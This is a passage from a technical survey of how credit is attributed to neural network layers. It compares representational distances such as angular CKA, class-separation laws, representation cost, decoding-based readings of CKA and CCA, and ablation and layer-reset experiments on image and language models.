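Lange and colleagues applied these measures to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most were ResNets (residual image networks) with depths from 14 to 164 layers and five widths. Four were VGG networks, an older convolutional design without residual connections. The team trained every design from five random starting points and measured the paths of a selection of them on 1,000 test images. Every design averaged between 90.7% and 95.4% test accuracy, so differences in their paths do not simply reflect whether the networks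 learned the task.

The networks approached the labels indirectly. In a two-dimensional plot of the distances, their paths left the geodesic between the images and the labels and returned to it near the end. Networks of different depth, width and design followed nearly the same path.

To test whether this route depended on the task, Lange and colleagues trained similar networks on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, and ran the CIFAR-10 test images through them. The two groups of paths started together and then diverged. This fits the idea that image networks share their early processing and specialise later. However, the comparison is weakened because the second group of networks processed enlarged images from a collection they were not trained on.

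The split into progress and deviation shows how indirect the paths are. In their 2022 paper, Lange and colleagues found that for every 0.1 radians of progress (5.7 degrees), a block deviated by about 0.3 radians (17.2 degrees), and the ratio was similar in ResNets and VGG networks. By the formulas above, the direction of such a step is about 72 degrees off the direction to the target. A step that started one radian from the target would reduce the distance by only 0.065 radians. One that started 0.2 radians away would finish 0.32 radians away, so a layer can make positive progress and still end up further from the target.

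In deeper networks, each block made less progress and deviated less, with both falling roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. When Lange and colleagues plotted the distance to the labels against relative depth, the curves for ResNets of different depths almost coincided, which suggests that a deeper network spreads a similar path over more steps. In VGG networks, progress depended more on the absolute number of layers. At a given depth, wider ResNets deviated less.

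The steps also changed direction along the path. All the networks moved only slightly towards the labels in their early layers and much more strongly in the last few. A distance-based attribution would therefore give most of the credit to the late layers, even if they depended heavily on features computed by the early layers.

Training made the paths bend more, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to straighten them. They measured the interior angle between each step and the one before it, which is 180 degrees on a straight path and 90 degrees at a right-angled turn. The angles were slightly above 90 degrees before training and moved closer to 90 as training went on. In shallow and wide networks the turns became sharper. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but this cannot explain why trained paths bend more than untrained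 ones. The result conflicts with a 2020 theory by Chan and colleagues, in which residual blocks act as small steps that all improve the same objective and so should point in roughly the same direction.

Progress along the fixed geodesic was more informative about training. In a 14-layer ResNet, progress was zero at every layer before training, even though the layers already moved the representation away from the input. It began to rise within the first few dozen batches of images.

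### Why the paths are indirect

Lange and colleagues give three possible explanations. The paths may be short under some other distance that better reflects how hard a transformation is to compute. Networks may also be inefficient, in which case a training penalty could shorten their paths. Or they may take the shortest path that their architecture allows. Lange and colleagues argue that the last explanation must be at least partly right, because a single block has too few weights to move the representation in every direction. With 1,000 images, the space of angular CKA has 499,499 dimensions. Wider networks have more weights in each block and deviate less, which supports this explanation.

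The formula for the geodesic gives a more specific reason. Every point on it between the input and the labels is a weighted sum of their two Gram matrices, and a representation has such a Gram matrix if it holds a copy of the input next to a copy of the labels. To follow the geodesic, a network would have to compute the correct labels at low weight in its first layer, then gradually increase their weight while reducing the image's. Block 1 of the example network stays on the geodesic because it computes the complete answer in one step and leaves the input in place. An image network that first detects edges and then shapes builds features that are part of neither the image's pixels nor the labels, and these features take it off the geodesic. Its deviation may therefore be necessary for the computation.

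Another problem is that a distance is the same in both directions, but a computation may be harder in one direction than the other. Block 1 has to multiply two inputs to produce $ab$, while undoing its work only requires deleting a coordinate, yet angular CKA gives 35.3 degrees for both. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their distances may not measure how complex a function is, and that a measure of complexity would probably not be a standard distance. They point out that mathematicians have extended shortest paths, angles and projections to asymmetric distances in the theory of Finsler manifolds, so the framework could still work with an asymmetric distance.

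### Equal shares on a logarithmic scale

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, also follow a network's approach to its labels, but they measure how well each layer separates the classes. Let $x_{ki}$ be a layer's activations for input $i$ of class $k$, $\bar x_k$ the average for that class, $n_k$ the number of its inputs, and $\bar x$ the average over all $n$ inputs. They compute the scatter between classes and within them:

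$$SS_b = \frac1n\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)(\bar x_k-\bar x)^\top, \qquad SS_w = \frac1n\sum_k\sum_i (x_{ki}-\bar x_k)(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)^\top.$$

The separation fuzziness is then

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(SS_w\,SS_b^{+}),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries and $SS_b^{+}$ is a generalised inverse. Fuzziness is high when the inputs of a class are widely scattered compared with the gaps between classes. He and Su found that in many trained image classifiers it falls by about the same factor $\rho$ at every layer:

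$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0.$$

Nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using three optimisation methods. In each network, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of fuzziness, $\log D_l$, was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, each layer multiplied fuzziness by about $\rho = 0.818$, so fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers.

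The shares are equal only on a logarithmic scale. With $\rho = 0.818$, every layer removes the same proportion of the fuzziness it receives, but the first layer removes 18% of the original fuzziness and the tenth removes only 3%. The first layer therefore ranks far above the tenth by absolute reduction but equal to it by ratio, and nothing in the network makes one scale more correct than the other.

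The law appeared only late in training, after the early layers had learned to separate the classes and the later ones had caught up. In residual networks it held from block to block, but not between layers within a block. It did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. It also did not hold for the language model BERT, which He and Su suggest is because language models learn features of single tokens rather than of whole sentences.

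They also prove that equal ratios make the total reduction least sensitive to a small, equal change in every layer's ratio, though they consider such uniform changes unlikely in practice. They conclude from the law that all layers or blocks are "created equal" as units of interpretation, and that a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction. This goes further than the evidence, because two layers can reduce fuzziness by the same factor while computing quite different features, and the law does not show what would happen if one of them were missing.

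Later work suggests that equal shares depend on how a network is trained. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, use a simpler measure,

$$D_l = \log\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_l^w)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_l^b)},$$

where $\Sigma_l^w$ and $\Sigma_l^b$ are the covariances within and between classes at layer $l$. They define the layer's contribution as $d_l = D_{l-1} - D_l$, a distance reduction in all but name. Training the same network on handwritten digits with three different settings gave three very different divisions of the work. When the layers were strongly nonlinear and training involved little randomness, the late layers contributed most. More randomness evened out the contributions, and a large amount shifted them to the early layers. It made little difference whether the randomness came from noisy data, a higher learning rate,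 smaller batches or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Shi and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a mechanical model, a row of blocks connected by springs. One end is fixed, and a force pulls the other end towards the target. The extension of each spring stands for a layer's contribution, and friction stands for nonlinearity. A block stops moving when the difference between the pulls on its two sides no longer exceeds the friction $\mu$. With springs of stiffness $k$, this gives

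$$d_{l+1} - d_l = \frac{\mu}{k},$$

so each layer contributes slightly more than the one before. Shaking the blocks reduces the effective friction and evens out the extensions. To explain why a lot of noise favours the early layers, the model also needs more friction against backward movement than against forward movement. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that noise accumulates on its way through the network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest training signals.

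The networks with the most even contributions also had the highest test accuracy, and adding dropout to one image network improved both. He and Su report a similar link. An even division may be a sign of good training settings, but He and Su also found networks that performed well on test data without following the law.

Mathematicians have proved versions of the law only for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the weight matrices start out orthogonal and that the input features are uncorrelated with equal variance. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) shows that the scatter within classes shrinks at a geometric rate in deep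 linear networks, but notes that its measure differs from He and Su's. Linear transformations leave their measure, fuzziness, roughly unchanged. He and Su conclude that nonlinearity is essential to their law, so a proof for linear networks can't fully explain it. Shi and colleagues describe the linear result as brittle because adding nonlinearity upsets the balance.

### Measuring a path by its weights

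A measure of difficulty can start from the weights that a transformation needs. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, defines the representation cost of a function $f$ as the smallest sum of squared weights $\theta$ with which a network of depth $L$ can compute it on the inputs $\Omega$:

$$R(f;\Omega,L) = \min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Many training procedures penalise this sum, so networks tend towards functions that are cheap in this sense. In a network that reaches the minimum, the cost divides exactly at any layer $l$ into the cost of producing that layer's representation $\tilde\alpha_l$ from the input and the cost of getting from there to the output:

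$$R(f;\Omega,L) = R(\tilde\alpha_l;\Omega,l) + R(\sigma(\tilde\alpha_l)\to f;\Omega,L-l).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the network's nonlinear function. The hidden representations thus form a cheapest path from input to output.

Unlike a distance, representation cost depends on the direction, which is the asymmetry that Lange and colleagues wanted. For an $L$-layer linear network that multiplies a single number by $s$, the cost is $L\,s^{2/L}$. With ten layers, the cost is 25.1 for multiplying by 100 and 4.0 for dividing by 100.

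It is nevertheless a poor way to rank layers. In a network with no bias terms that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $c$ and dividing the next layer's by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. The sum $c^2\lVert W_l\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{l+1}\rVert^2/c^2$ is smallest when its two terms are equal, so at the minimum every layer has the same share of the cost, whatever it computes. The cost is also hard to calculate, because Jacot has no explicit formula for deep nonlinear networks and approximates it for very large depths.

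The theory does offer a reason why an indirect path can be the cheapest. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study residual networks whose stream partly leaks away between layers, so that the weights have to rebuild whatever the network keeps. If $A$ is the representation at some depth, $\partial A$ its rate of change and $\tilde L$ a parameter that acts like depth, the cost at that point is

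$$\frac{\tilde L}{2}\lVert A\rVert_K^2 + \langle\partial A, A\rangle_K + \frac{1}{2\tilde L}\lVert\partial A\rVert_K^2,$$

where the subscript marks a norm that counts the weights required. The first term is the price of keeping the representation as it is, which grows with its number of dimensions. The last is the price of changing it, which favours a straight path. The middle term plays only a minor role.

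As $\tilde L$ grows, the penalty for keeping information dominates. The optimal path then moves quickly to a representation with few dimensions, changes slowly through most of the layers, and moves quickly to the output at the end, even if this path is much longer than the direct one. In an experiment with a function that maps 20 numbers to 20 numbers through only five intermediate ones, the middle layers of the trained networks used five dimensions and hardly changed the representation.

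In the leaky network, these middle layers need nonzero weights to preserve the information, even though their step length would suggest that they contribute almost nothing. An ordinary residual network has no leak, but Jacot and Kaiser show that an ordinary network with very large outputs is equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs.

Researchers have also tried to shorten the paths directly. *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) trains a residual network to fit its data while minimising the squared length of every block's addition, summed over blocks and inputs:

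$$\min_\theta \sum_x\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert f_l(h_{l-1})\rVert^2.$$

The paper reports that the penalty makes the learned function more regular even when training does not find the best solution. This only partly answers the question Lange and colleagues raise about training shorter paths, because the penalty applies to each input's path through the stream, whereas angular CKA tracks the arrangement of all inputs. For fixed endpoints, the sum of squared step lengths is also smallest when all steps are equal, so equal steps in a network trained this way may just reflect the penalty.

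### Speed and curvature without labels

For most text that a language model processes, there is no small set of class labels to serve as a destination. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, describe the path without one. They reduce each layer to the $r$ directions in which its activations vary most, where $r$ is the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance at the final layer. If the columns of $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are these directions at layers $a$ and $b$, the distance between the layers is

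$$d_{a,b} = \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{r}\theta_i^2\Bigr)^{1/2}, \qquad \theta_i = \arccos\sigma_i(Q_a^\top Q_b),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. The speed at a layer is its distance to the next layer. The curvature comes from the triangle formed by three consecutive layers and equals four times its area divided by the product of its three sides. It is zero on a straight path and higher at sharper turns.

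This distance is sensitive to different changes than angular CKA is. A layer that rotates the whole representation can have a high speed but zero step length in angular CKA. A layer that doubles one of the $r$ leading features may have zero speed, because the set of leading directions stays the same.

The study covered 31 models and 30 sets of language tasks. On average, the curvature peaked at 56% of the depth in 13 text-embedding models that read in both directions, at 89% in 12 embedding models built on one-directional language models, and at 78% in six general language models. The depth of the sharpest turn therefore varies with the kind of model, but the curvature does not show whether a turn leads towards a useful answer.

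Jiang, Yang and Tam also tested whether the measures predict performance without labelled data. The distance between the first and last layers correlated most strongly with the embedding models' benchmark scores. However, this distance can be at most $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt r$, so a model whose final layer varies in more directions can reach a higher value for that reason alone. Speed and curvature helped in choosing layers to delete only when few were deleted, whereas a measure of how closely each layer's grouping of the inputs matches the final layer's did better than random choice when deleting 15% or 20% of the layers.

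### The example network by these other measures

The measures of class separation give extreme results for the example network. He and Su's fuzziness is zero at all four stages. At the start, the classes are not separated at all, but the fuzziness is zero because they have the same average, which makes $SS_b$ and its generalised inverse zero. From block 1 onward, it is zero because the classes differ only along the third coordinate, and there is no scatter within either class in that direction. Once the label is present, leftover inputs do not affect this measure, much as they do not affect a linear probe.

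Shi and colleagues' measure includes scatter in every direction. At the four stages, the within-class variance is 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the between-class variance is 0, 1, 1 and 1. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore infinity, 0.69, 0 and minus infinity. Blocks 1 and 3 make infinite contributions and block 2 contributes 0.69, so the distance cannot be divided into finite shares.

Representation cost does not apply because the example specifies each block's operation directly and has no weight matrices. The subspace speeds are undefined because the final state varies in only one direction, which makes $r$ equal to 1, but all three features have the same variance after block 1, so there is no single leading direction. The distance between the first and last states is still 90 degrees, since every direction in the plane of $a$ and $b$ is perpendicular to that of $ab$. Under angular CKA, the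 path's interior angles are 120 degrees after block 1 and 90 degrees after block 2.

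## How distance measures relate to what can be decoded

In the example network, probing gives block 1 all the credit for making the label decodable, whereas distance reduction gives 61% of the credit to blocks 2 and 3. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that the two methods are closely related, even though a probe tests for one property and CKA compares whole arrangements of inputs. CKA and CCA both compare what linear probes recover from two layers, averaged over many possible targets, and they differ in how they penalise the probe.

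### The best readout under a penalty

Let $X$ be a layer's representation of $m$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted, and let the target $z$ be a list of $m$ numbers, one per input. A linear readout of the layer is $Xw$ for some weights $w$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac1m z^\top Xw - \frac12\, w^\top G w, \qquad G = a\,C_X + b\,I,$$

where $C_X = X^\top X/m$ is the layer's covariance matrix. The first term rewards agreement with the target. The second is a penalty with two parts:

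$$w^\top G w = \frac{a}{m}\lVert Xw\rVert^2 + b\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The constant $a$ sets the price of a large output and $b$ the price of large weights. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, this is ordinary least squares, and with $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$ it is ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights $w^*$ and the readout they produce:

$$w^* = \frac1m G^{-1}X^\top z, \qquad Xw^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac1m XG^{-1}X^\top.$$

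The best readout from a second layer $Y$ is $K_Y z$. The decoding similarity of the two layers for this target is the inner product of their readouts, $z^\top K_X K_Y z$. It is high when both layers give strong readouts that agree input by input.

Uncorrelated features make the effect of the penalty visible. If feature $i$ has variance $v_i$, the readout takes the part of the target that lies along that feature and multiplies it by

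$$g_i = \frac{v_i}{a v_i + b}.$$

Under a pure weight penalty, $g_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, because a strong feature needs only small weights. A pure activity penalty makes $g_i$ the same for every feature that is present, however weak.

### Averaging over targets gives CKA and CCA

Now let the target be random, with variance one and no correlation between its values for different inputs, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$. The average decoding similarity is then

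$$\mathbb{E}\,[z^\top K_X K_Y z] = \mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y).$$

With $a=0$, $K_X$ is the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ divided by $mb$. Dividing the average by the lengths of the two matrices cancels the constants and leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0$, $K_X$ becomes the matrix that projects a target onto the space of linear functions of the layer's activations. The trace is then the sum of the squared canonical correlations, and for layers of equal width the normalised score is the CCA similarity $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$.

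*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced a distance of the same name that lies between the two. It uses the ridge penalty and averages the squared difference between the readouts instead of their inner product.

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | Weight of a feature with variance $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | proportional to $v$ |
| GULP | 1 | $\lambda$ | $v/(v+\lambda)$ |
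| CCA | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is taken over uncorrelated targets, which are arbitrary labellings in which two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite values as equal ones. Harvey and colleagues also give the formula for other target distributions, $\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_z K_Y)$ with $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. Unlike standard CKA, this version could favour targets that take similar values on similar inputs.

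### The Procrustes bound

Procrustes distance is not itself an average over readouts, but it limits one. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between the two representations after multiplying each by $G^{-1/2}/\sqrt m$, and let $\bar d^{\,2}$ be the average squared difference between their readouts. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ both have trace one, then

$$\frac{P^4}{N_{\mathrm{eff}}} \;\le\; \bar d^{\,2} \;\le\; \frac{4P^2-P^4}{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i|\mu_i|)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}.$$

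Here $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X - K_Y$, and the participation ratio $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the two matrices differ. Since $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is at least 2, a small Procrustes distance always means that the readouts are close on average. Close readouts constrain the Procrustes distance less tightly, because the left-hand inequality only gives $P^4 \le N_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\bar d^{\,2}$. If the matrices differ in many dimensions, $P$ can be large even though the readouts barely differ.

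Suppose two layers each have 100 equally strong features and nothing in common. Then $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 200 and $P^2$ is at its maximum of 2, but $\bar d^{\,2}$ is only 0.02. Each layer divides its variance among so many features that its readout of a random target is close to zero, and two readouts near zero are close to each other. CKA divides by the lengths of the readouts, so it is 0 for this pair and reflects the difference. Dividing by the lengths does not help when the layers share a dominant feature, which is why replacing ten weak features barely changed angular CKA in the earlier example, where $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 20.

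### Probe credit and distance credit for one label

For layer attribution, the second "layer" is the label. Take a binary label that is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and suppose that it is one of the layer's uncorrelated features, with variance $v_y$. If $v$ is the vector of all the feature variances, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,y) = \frac{v_y}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \tan\delta = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{rest}}\rVert}{v_y},$$

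where $\delta$ is the angle to the label and $v_{\text{rest}}$ holds the variances of the other features. An unpenalised probe needs only $v_y > 0$ to recover the label perfectly.

A layer can therefore earn distance credit but no probe credit by shrinking $v_{\text{rest}}$, as blocks 2 and 3 of the example network do. If a representation consists of the label alone, nothing else can be decoded from it. After block 1, $a$ and $b$ can also be decoded from the network's state, which increases the distance to the label. If the label were the only target in the average, the normalised decoding similarity between the states after blocks 1, 2 and 3 would be exactly 1, and blocks 2 and 3 would earn no credit by this measure either.

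Distance credit also depends on amplitude. If a layer inserted after block 1 doubles the third coordinate, the state becomes $(a, b, 2ab)$. The variance vector changes from $(1,1,1)$ to $(1,1,4)$, CKA with the label rises from $1/\sqrt3$ to $4/\sqrt{18}$, and the angle falls from 54.7 to 19.5 degrees. The inserted layer only rescales a product that block 1 already computed, but it receives 35.3 degrees of credit, exactly as much as block 1 received for the multiplication.

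One could reply that amplitude matters to a network whose later weights are fixed. With the original readout, doubling the label raises the accuracy of the provisional answer after block 1 from 75% to 87.5%. But later weights can also compensate, as in the rescaling of ReLU weights described earlier, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) apply to single units in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The equivalent change here is to let block 1 write the label at a different amplitude and have the final readout undo it. All three networks below give the same output for every input:

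| Amplitude of the label | Distance share of block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 84.4% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 10.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |

The least-squares probe gives block 1 the whole credit in every row.

Whitening the representation first removes the effect of amplitude. It rescales the uncorrelated directions to equal variance, which has the same effect as replacing the weight penalty with the activity penalty, and the angle after block 1 is then 54.7 degrees at any amplitude. (Ridge weights with $\lambda = 1$ give 41.5 degrees for the doubled label, between the two extremes.) Whitening does not remove the credit for erasing features, however. For a whitened layer that uses $n$ directions,

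$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,y) = \frac{R^2}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the probe explains. Blocks 2 and 3 reduce $n$ from 3 to 2 to 1, so they still move closer to the label. Reporting $R^2$ itself removes this effect too, but that is just the probe.

### Features of unequal strength in trained networks

Large differences in amplitude also arise in ordinary training. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one linear and easy, the other highly nonlinear. It generalised perfectly on both, and its last layer read both out linearly. In the layer before, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A probe on that layer would decode both equally well, but CKA with a label is proportional to the variance the label explains, so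 it would be about ten times higher for the easy feature.

The gap arises partly because the network learns easy features sooner. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The credit a layer gets from a distance measure therefore partly reflects the layer's training history, and is likely to be too low if the layer computes something difficult.

Whitening is a risky remedy because it gives a direction that contains only noise the same weight as one that carries the answer. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, since many components of a representation are just noise. A ridge penalty limits this bias by giving little weight to directions whose variance is well below $\lambda$, but the researcher must then choose and report $\lambda$.

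### When the two kinds of share should agree

Usually the label is not a single feature of the layer but correlates with several. If $r_i$ is its correlation with feature $i$, the two scores are

$$R^2 = \sum_i r_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,y) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, r_i^2}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A layer's CKA with a label is proportional to the label's $R^2$ across layers if all features have equal variance and the number of features stays the same. Converting CKA to an angle adds some distortion, but little when CKA is small, because the arccosine is nearly linear there. With 100 features of equal variance, CKA with one label can't exceed 0.1, so the layers' shares of the angle match their shares of $R^2$ almost exactly. The shares diverge when layers compress the representation or amplify some features, as the late layers of a classifier often do.

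Distance measures should agree more closely with what can be decoded when the target is detailed, because less of the representation is then irrelevant. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a related result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. If two representations are equally useful for a detailed task, they are equally useful for any coarser task derived from it, such as naming the superclass instead of the class. In the limiting case, each representation can be reconstructed from the other, which guarantees that they are equally useful for every task.

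Two layers can support the same task equally well despite low representational similarity. Almudévar and Ortega often found this among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. A large CKA distance across a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer changed what can be decoded about the label. A small distance is better evidence that it did not, but only if the similarity is nearly perfect, since weak features hardly affect the score.

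How informative distances are also depends on how the network was trained. Braun and colleagues analysed every optimal solution of two-layer linear networks. The solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights all had the same pairwise similarities between inputs, determined by the training data. Solutions that were only robust to noisy inputs, or that generalised well, could have almost any similarities. In a nonlinear network for handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Penalising large weights favours the solutions least sensitive to weight noise, so distances should be more informative in networks trained this way.

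### Matching in decoding, differing in encoding

The decoding interpretation concerns what can be recovered from a layer as a whole. Bertram and colleagues object that two systems can match in what can be decoded from them but differ in encoding, meaning how the representation is divided among individual units. To compare encoding, they represent each unit as a point positioned by its responses to all the inputs, then measure the similarity of the resulting clouds of points using Gromov–Wasserstein distance. In their digit networks, CKA was 0.976 whether or not the units specialised in single digits, while the Gromov–Wasserstein similarity was 0.958 among ordinary networks and 0.502 between specialised and ordinary ones.

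They found the same insensitivity in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, where a well-chosen 5% of the neurons brought the standard scores close to their maximum. One measure, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, did depend on how the chosen neurons were distributed. It fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one cortical area when the neurons came from a few tight clusters.

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that Harvey and colleagues had already shown CKA to be a measure of linear readouts, and that nobody designed it to establish that two networks share a mechanism. They added the controlled experiment, which has limits. The penalty that made units specialise also changed how sharply the units responded and how they were connected. The specialised networks were less accurate on blurred images, but the difference was significant only when averaged over heavy blur, not at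 any single blur level.

The objection limits what we can conclude from the credit assigned to whole layers, but it doesn't change that credit. Distance-based credit may show that layer 12 brings the representation closer to the label, but an engineer can't use it to decide which units of layer 12 to keep.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) does not discuss the critique, but its theorems suggest the opposite. Suppose that, at two neighbouring layers, the activations of one ReLU network are a linear function of another's, up to a constant shift. A ReLU unit bends its input at zero, and a linear map can't remove that bend, so the units that the task uses must match one to one, up to scale. If every network that solves the task needs at least $k$ such units in a layer of $n$ units, at least a fraction $k/n$ of its units have a match. For networks without redundant units, a match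 at a late layer also implies matches at earlier ones, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. On this view, if the task is hard enough, networks that match in decoding must also match in encoding.

This does not refute the digit experiment. Recognising digits is easy and may need few of the available units, which would make the guaranteed fraction small. A CKA of 0.976 still corresponds to an angle of 12.6 degrees, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants that determine how much mismatch their approximate theorems tolerate. They also agree that duplicated units and unequal scaling can distort raw CKA. In transformers, their unit-by-unit result holds inside the attention and MLP sublayers but not for the coordinates of the residual stream, where most layer-by-layer distances are measured.

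## Removing, replacing or resetting a layer

Probes, readouts and distances leave the network's computation unchanged. An intervention replaces a layer's output $f_l$ with a substitute $\tilde f_l$ and leaves the other layers' weights alone. The layer's effect is the resulting drop in the score $s$:

$$A_l = s - s(f_l \to \tilde f_l).$$

The procedure is called an ablation when the substitute represents the layer's absence. Researchers do not retrain the network afterwards, because the other layers could then learn to perform the missing layer's function.

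### Choosing the substitute

Each substitute tests something different and disturbs later layers in its own way.

| Intervention | What it tests | How it can disturb later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the block (zero ablation) | Whether the network can do without the block | The stream loses even the part that the block adds on every input |
| Use the block's mean output | Whether the input-dependent part of the output matters | The mean may be an output that the block never produces |
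| Use its output on another input (resample ablation) | Whether the output has to belong to this input | The output conflicts with the rest of the stream |
| Restore its initial weights | Whether the network needs what the block learned | The block adds an untrained function of its input |
| Draw new random weights | Whether the network also depends on the block's particular starting weights | The same, with weights the other layers never trained beside |
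| Overwrite it with a copy of another block | Whether the other block can do this one's job | One computation disappears and another runs twice |
| Exchange it with another block | Whether the order of the two matters | Both blocks receive unfamiliar inputs |

Skipping a block is the simplest method, but it sets the block's output to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is an arbitrary value. Later layers may also rely on the constant part of that output. Mean and resample ablation keep the constant part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what they remove. If all the inputs are grammatical English sentences of the same form, a block that handles only grammar will look unimportant, because its output on one sentence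 works equally well for another.

The mean is not always the milder substitute. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting features to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. One possible reason is that units in such networks often output exactly zero, so the next layer is used to it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant $c$ that does the least damage to the model's loss:

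$$\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{loss}(f_l \to c)\right] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}].$$

Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage than this.

None of these choices fully solves the problem of unfamiliar states. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation may create internal states that no input could produce and that the model was never trained to handle. A large drop in the score may therefore come partly from later layers malfunctioning.

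### Resetting a layer to its untrained weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) kept each layer in place but undid its training. They either restored the weights it had before the first training step (re-initialisation) or drew new ones from the same random distribution (re-randomisation). They called a layer ambient if this barely changed the network's error and critical otherwise.

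Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and recognised handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to its initial weights ruined accuracy only when it was the first layer. The first layer had evidently adapted during training to the particular initial weights of the layers above it, so those layers still worked with their initial weights but not with new random ones. How far a layer's weights moved during training had no obvious relation to whether resetting it ruined accuracy. Resets did less harm in wider networks and more harm in networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images.

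In VGG networks the critical layers were again near the input, while in ResNets they were spread over the whole depth. A ResNet consists of several stages that work at successively lower image resolutions, and the most sensitive blocks were near the start of each stage, so each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG network.

For ResNets, Zhang and colleagues compared resetting one block after training with two ways of doing without trained blocks from the beginning. The error rates, in percent, were:

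| Network and dataset | Intact | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen at random weights during training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

All three interventions leave out the first block of each stage. Resetting a single block of ResNet-152 raised the error by less than a percentage point on either dataset. But layers that were robust when reset one at a time were generally not robust when reset together. Resetting all the ambient blocks at once did much more damage, although the networks could tolerate resetting about half their layers if the researchers chose them carefully, for example by taking every other block.

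The last two columns also show that an untrained layer can be useful. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had an error of 35.75% with the blocks frozen at random weights and 41.50% without them. The trained layers evidently used what the random ones computed. A layer that survives a reset may therefore still contribute to the output, and only skipping it tests whether the network needs it.

These networks had no batch normalisation, which made some of them considerably less accurate than usual. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) repeated the experiment on speech recognition models. Larger models again had more ambient layers, and batch normalisation made models less robust to resets. The ambient layers were scattered through the model early in training and separated clearly from the critical ones only later.

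### Deleting and reordering blocks

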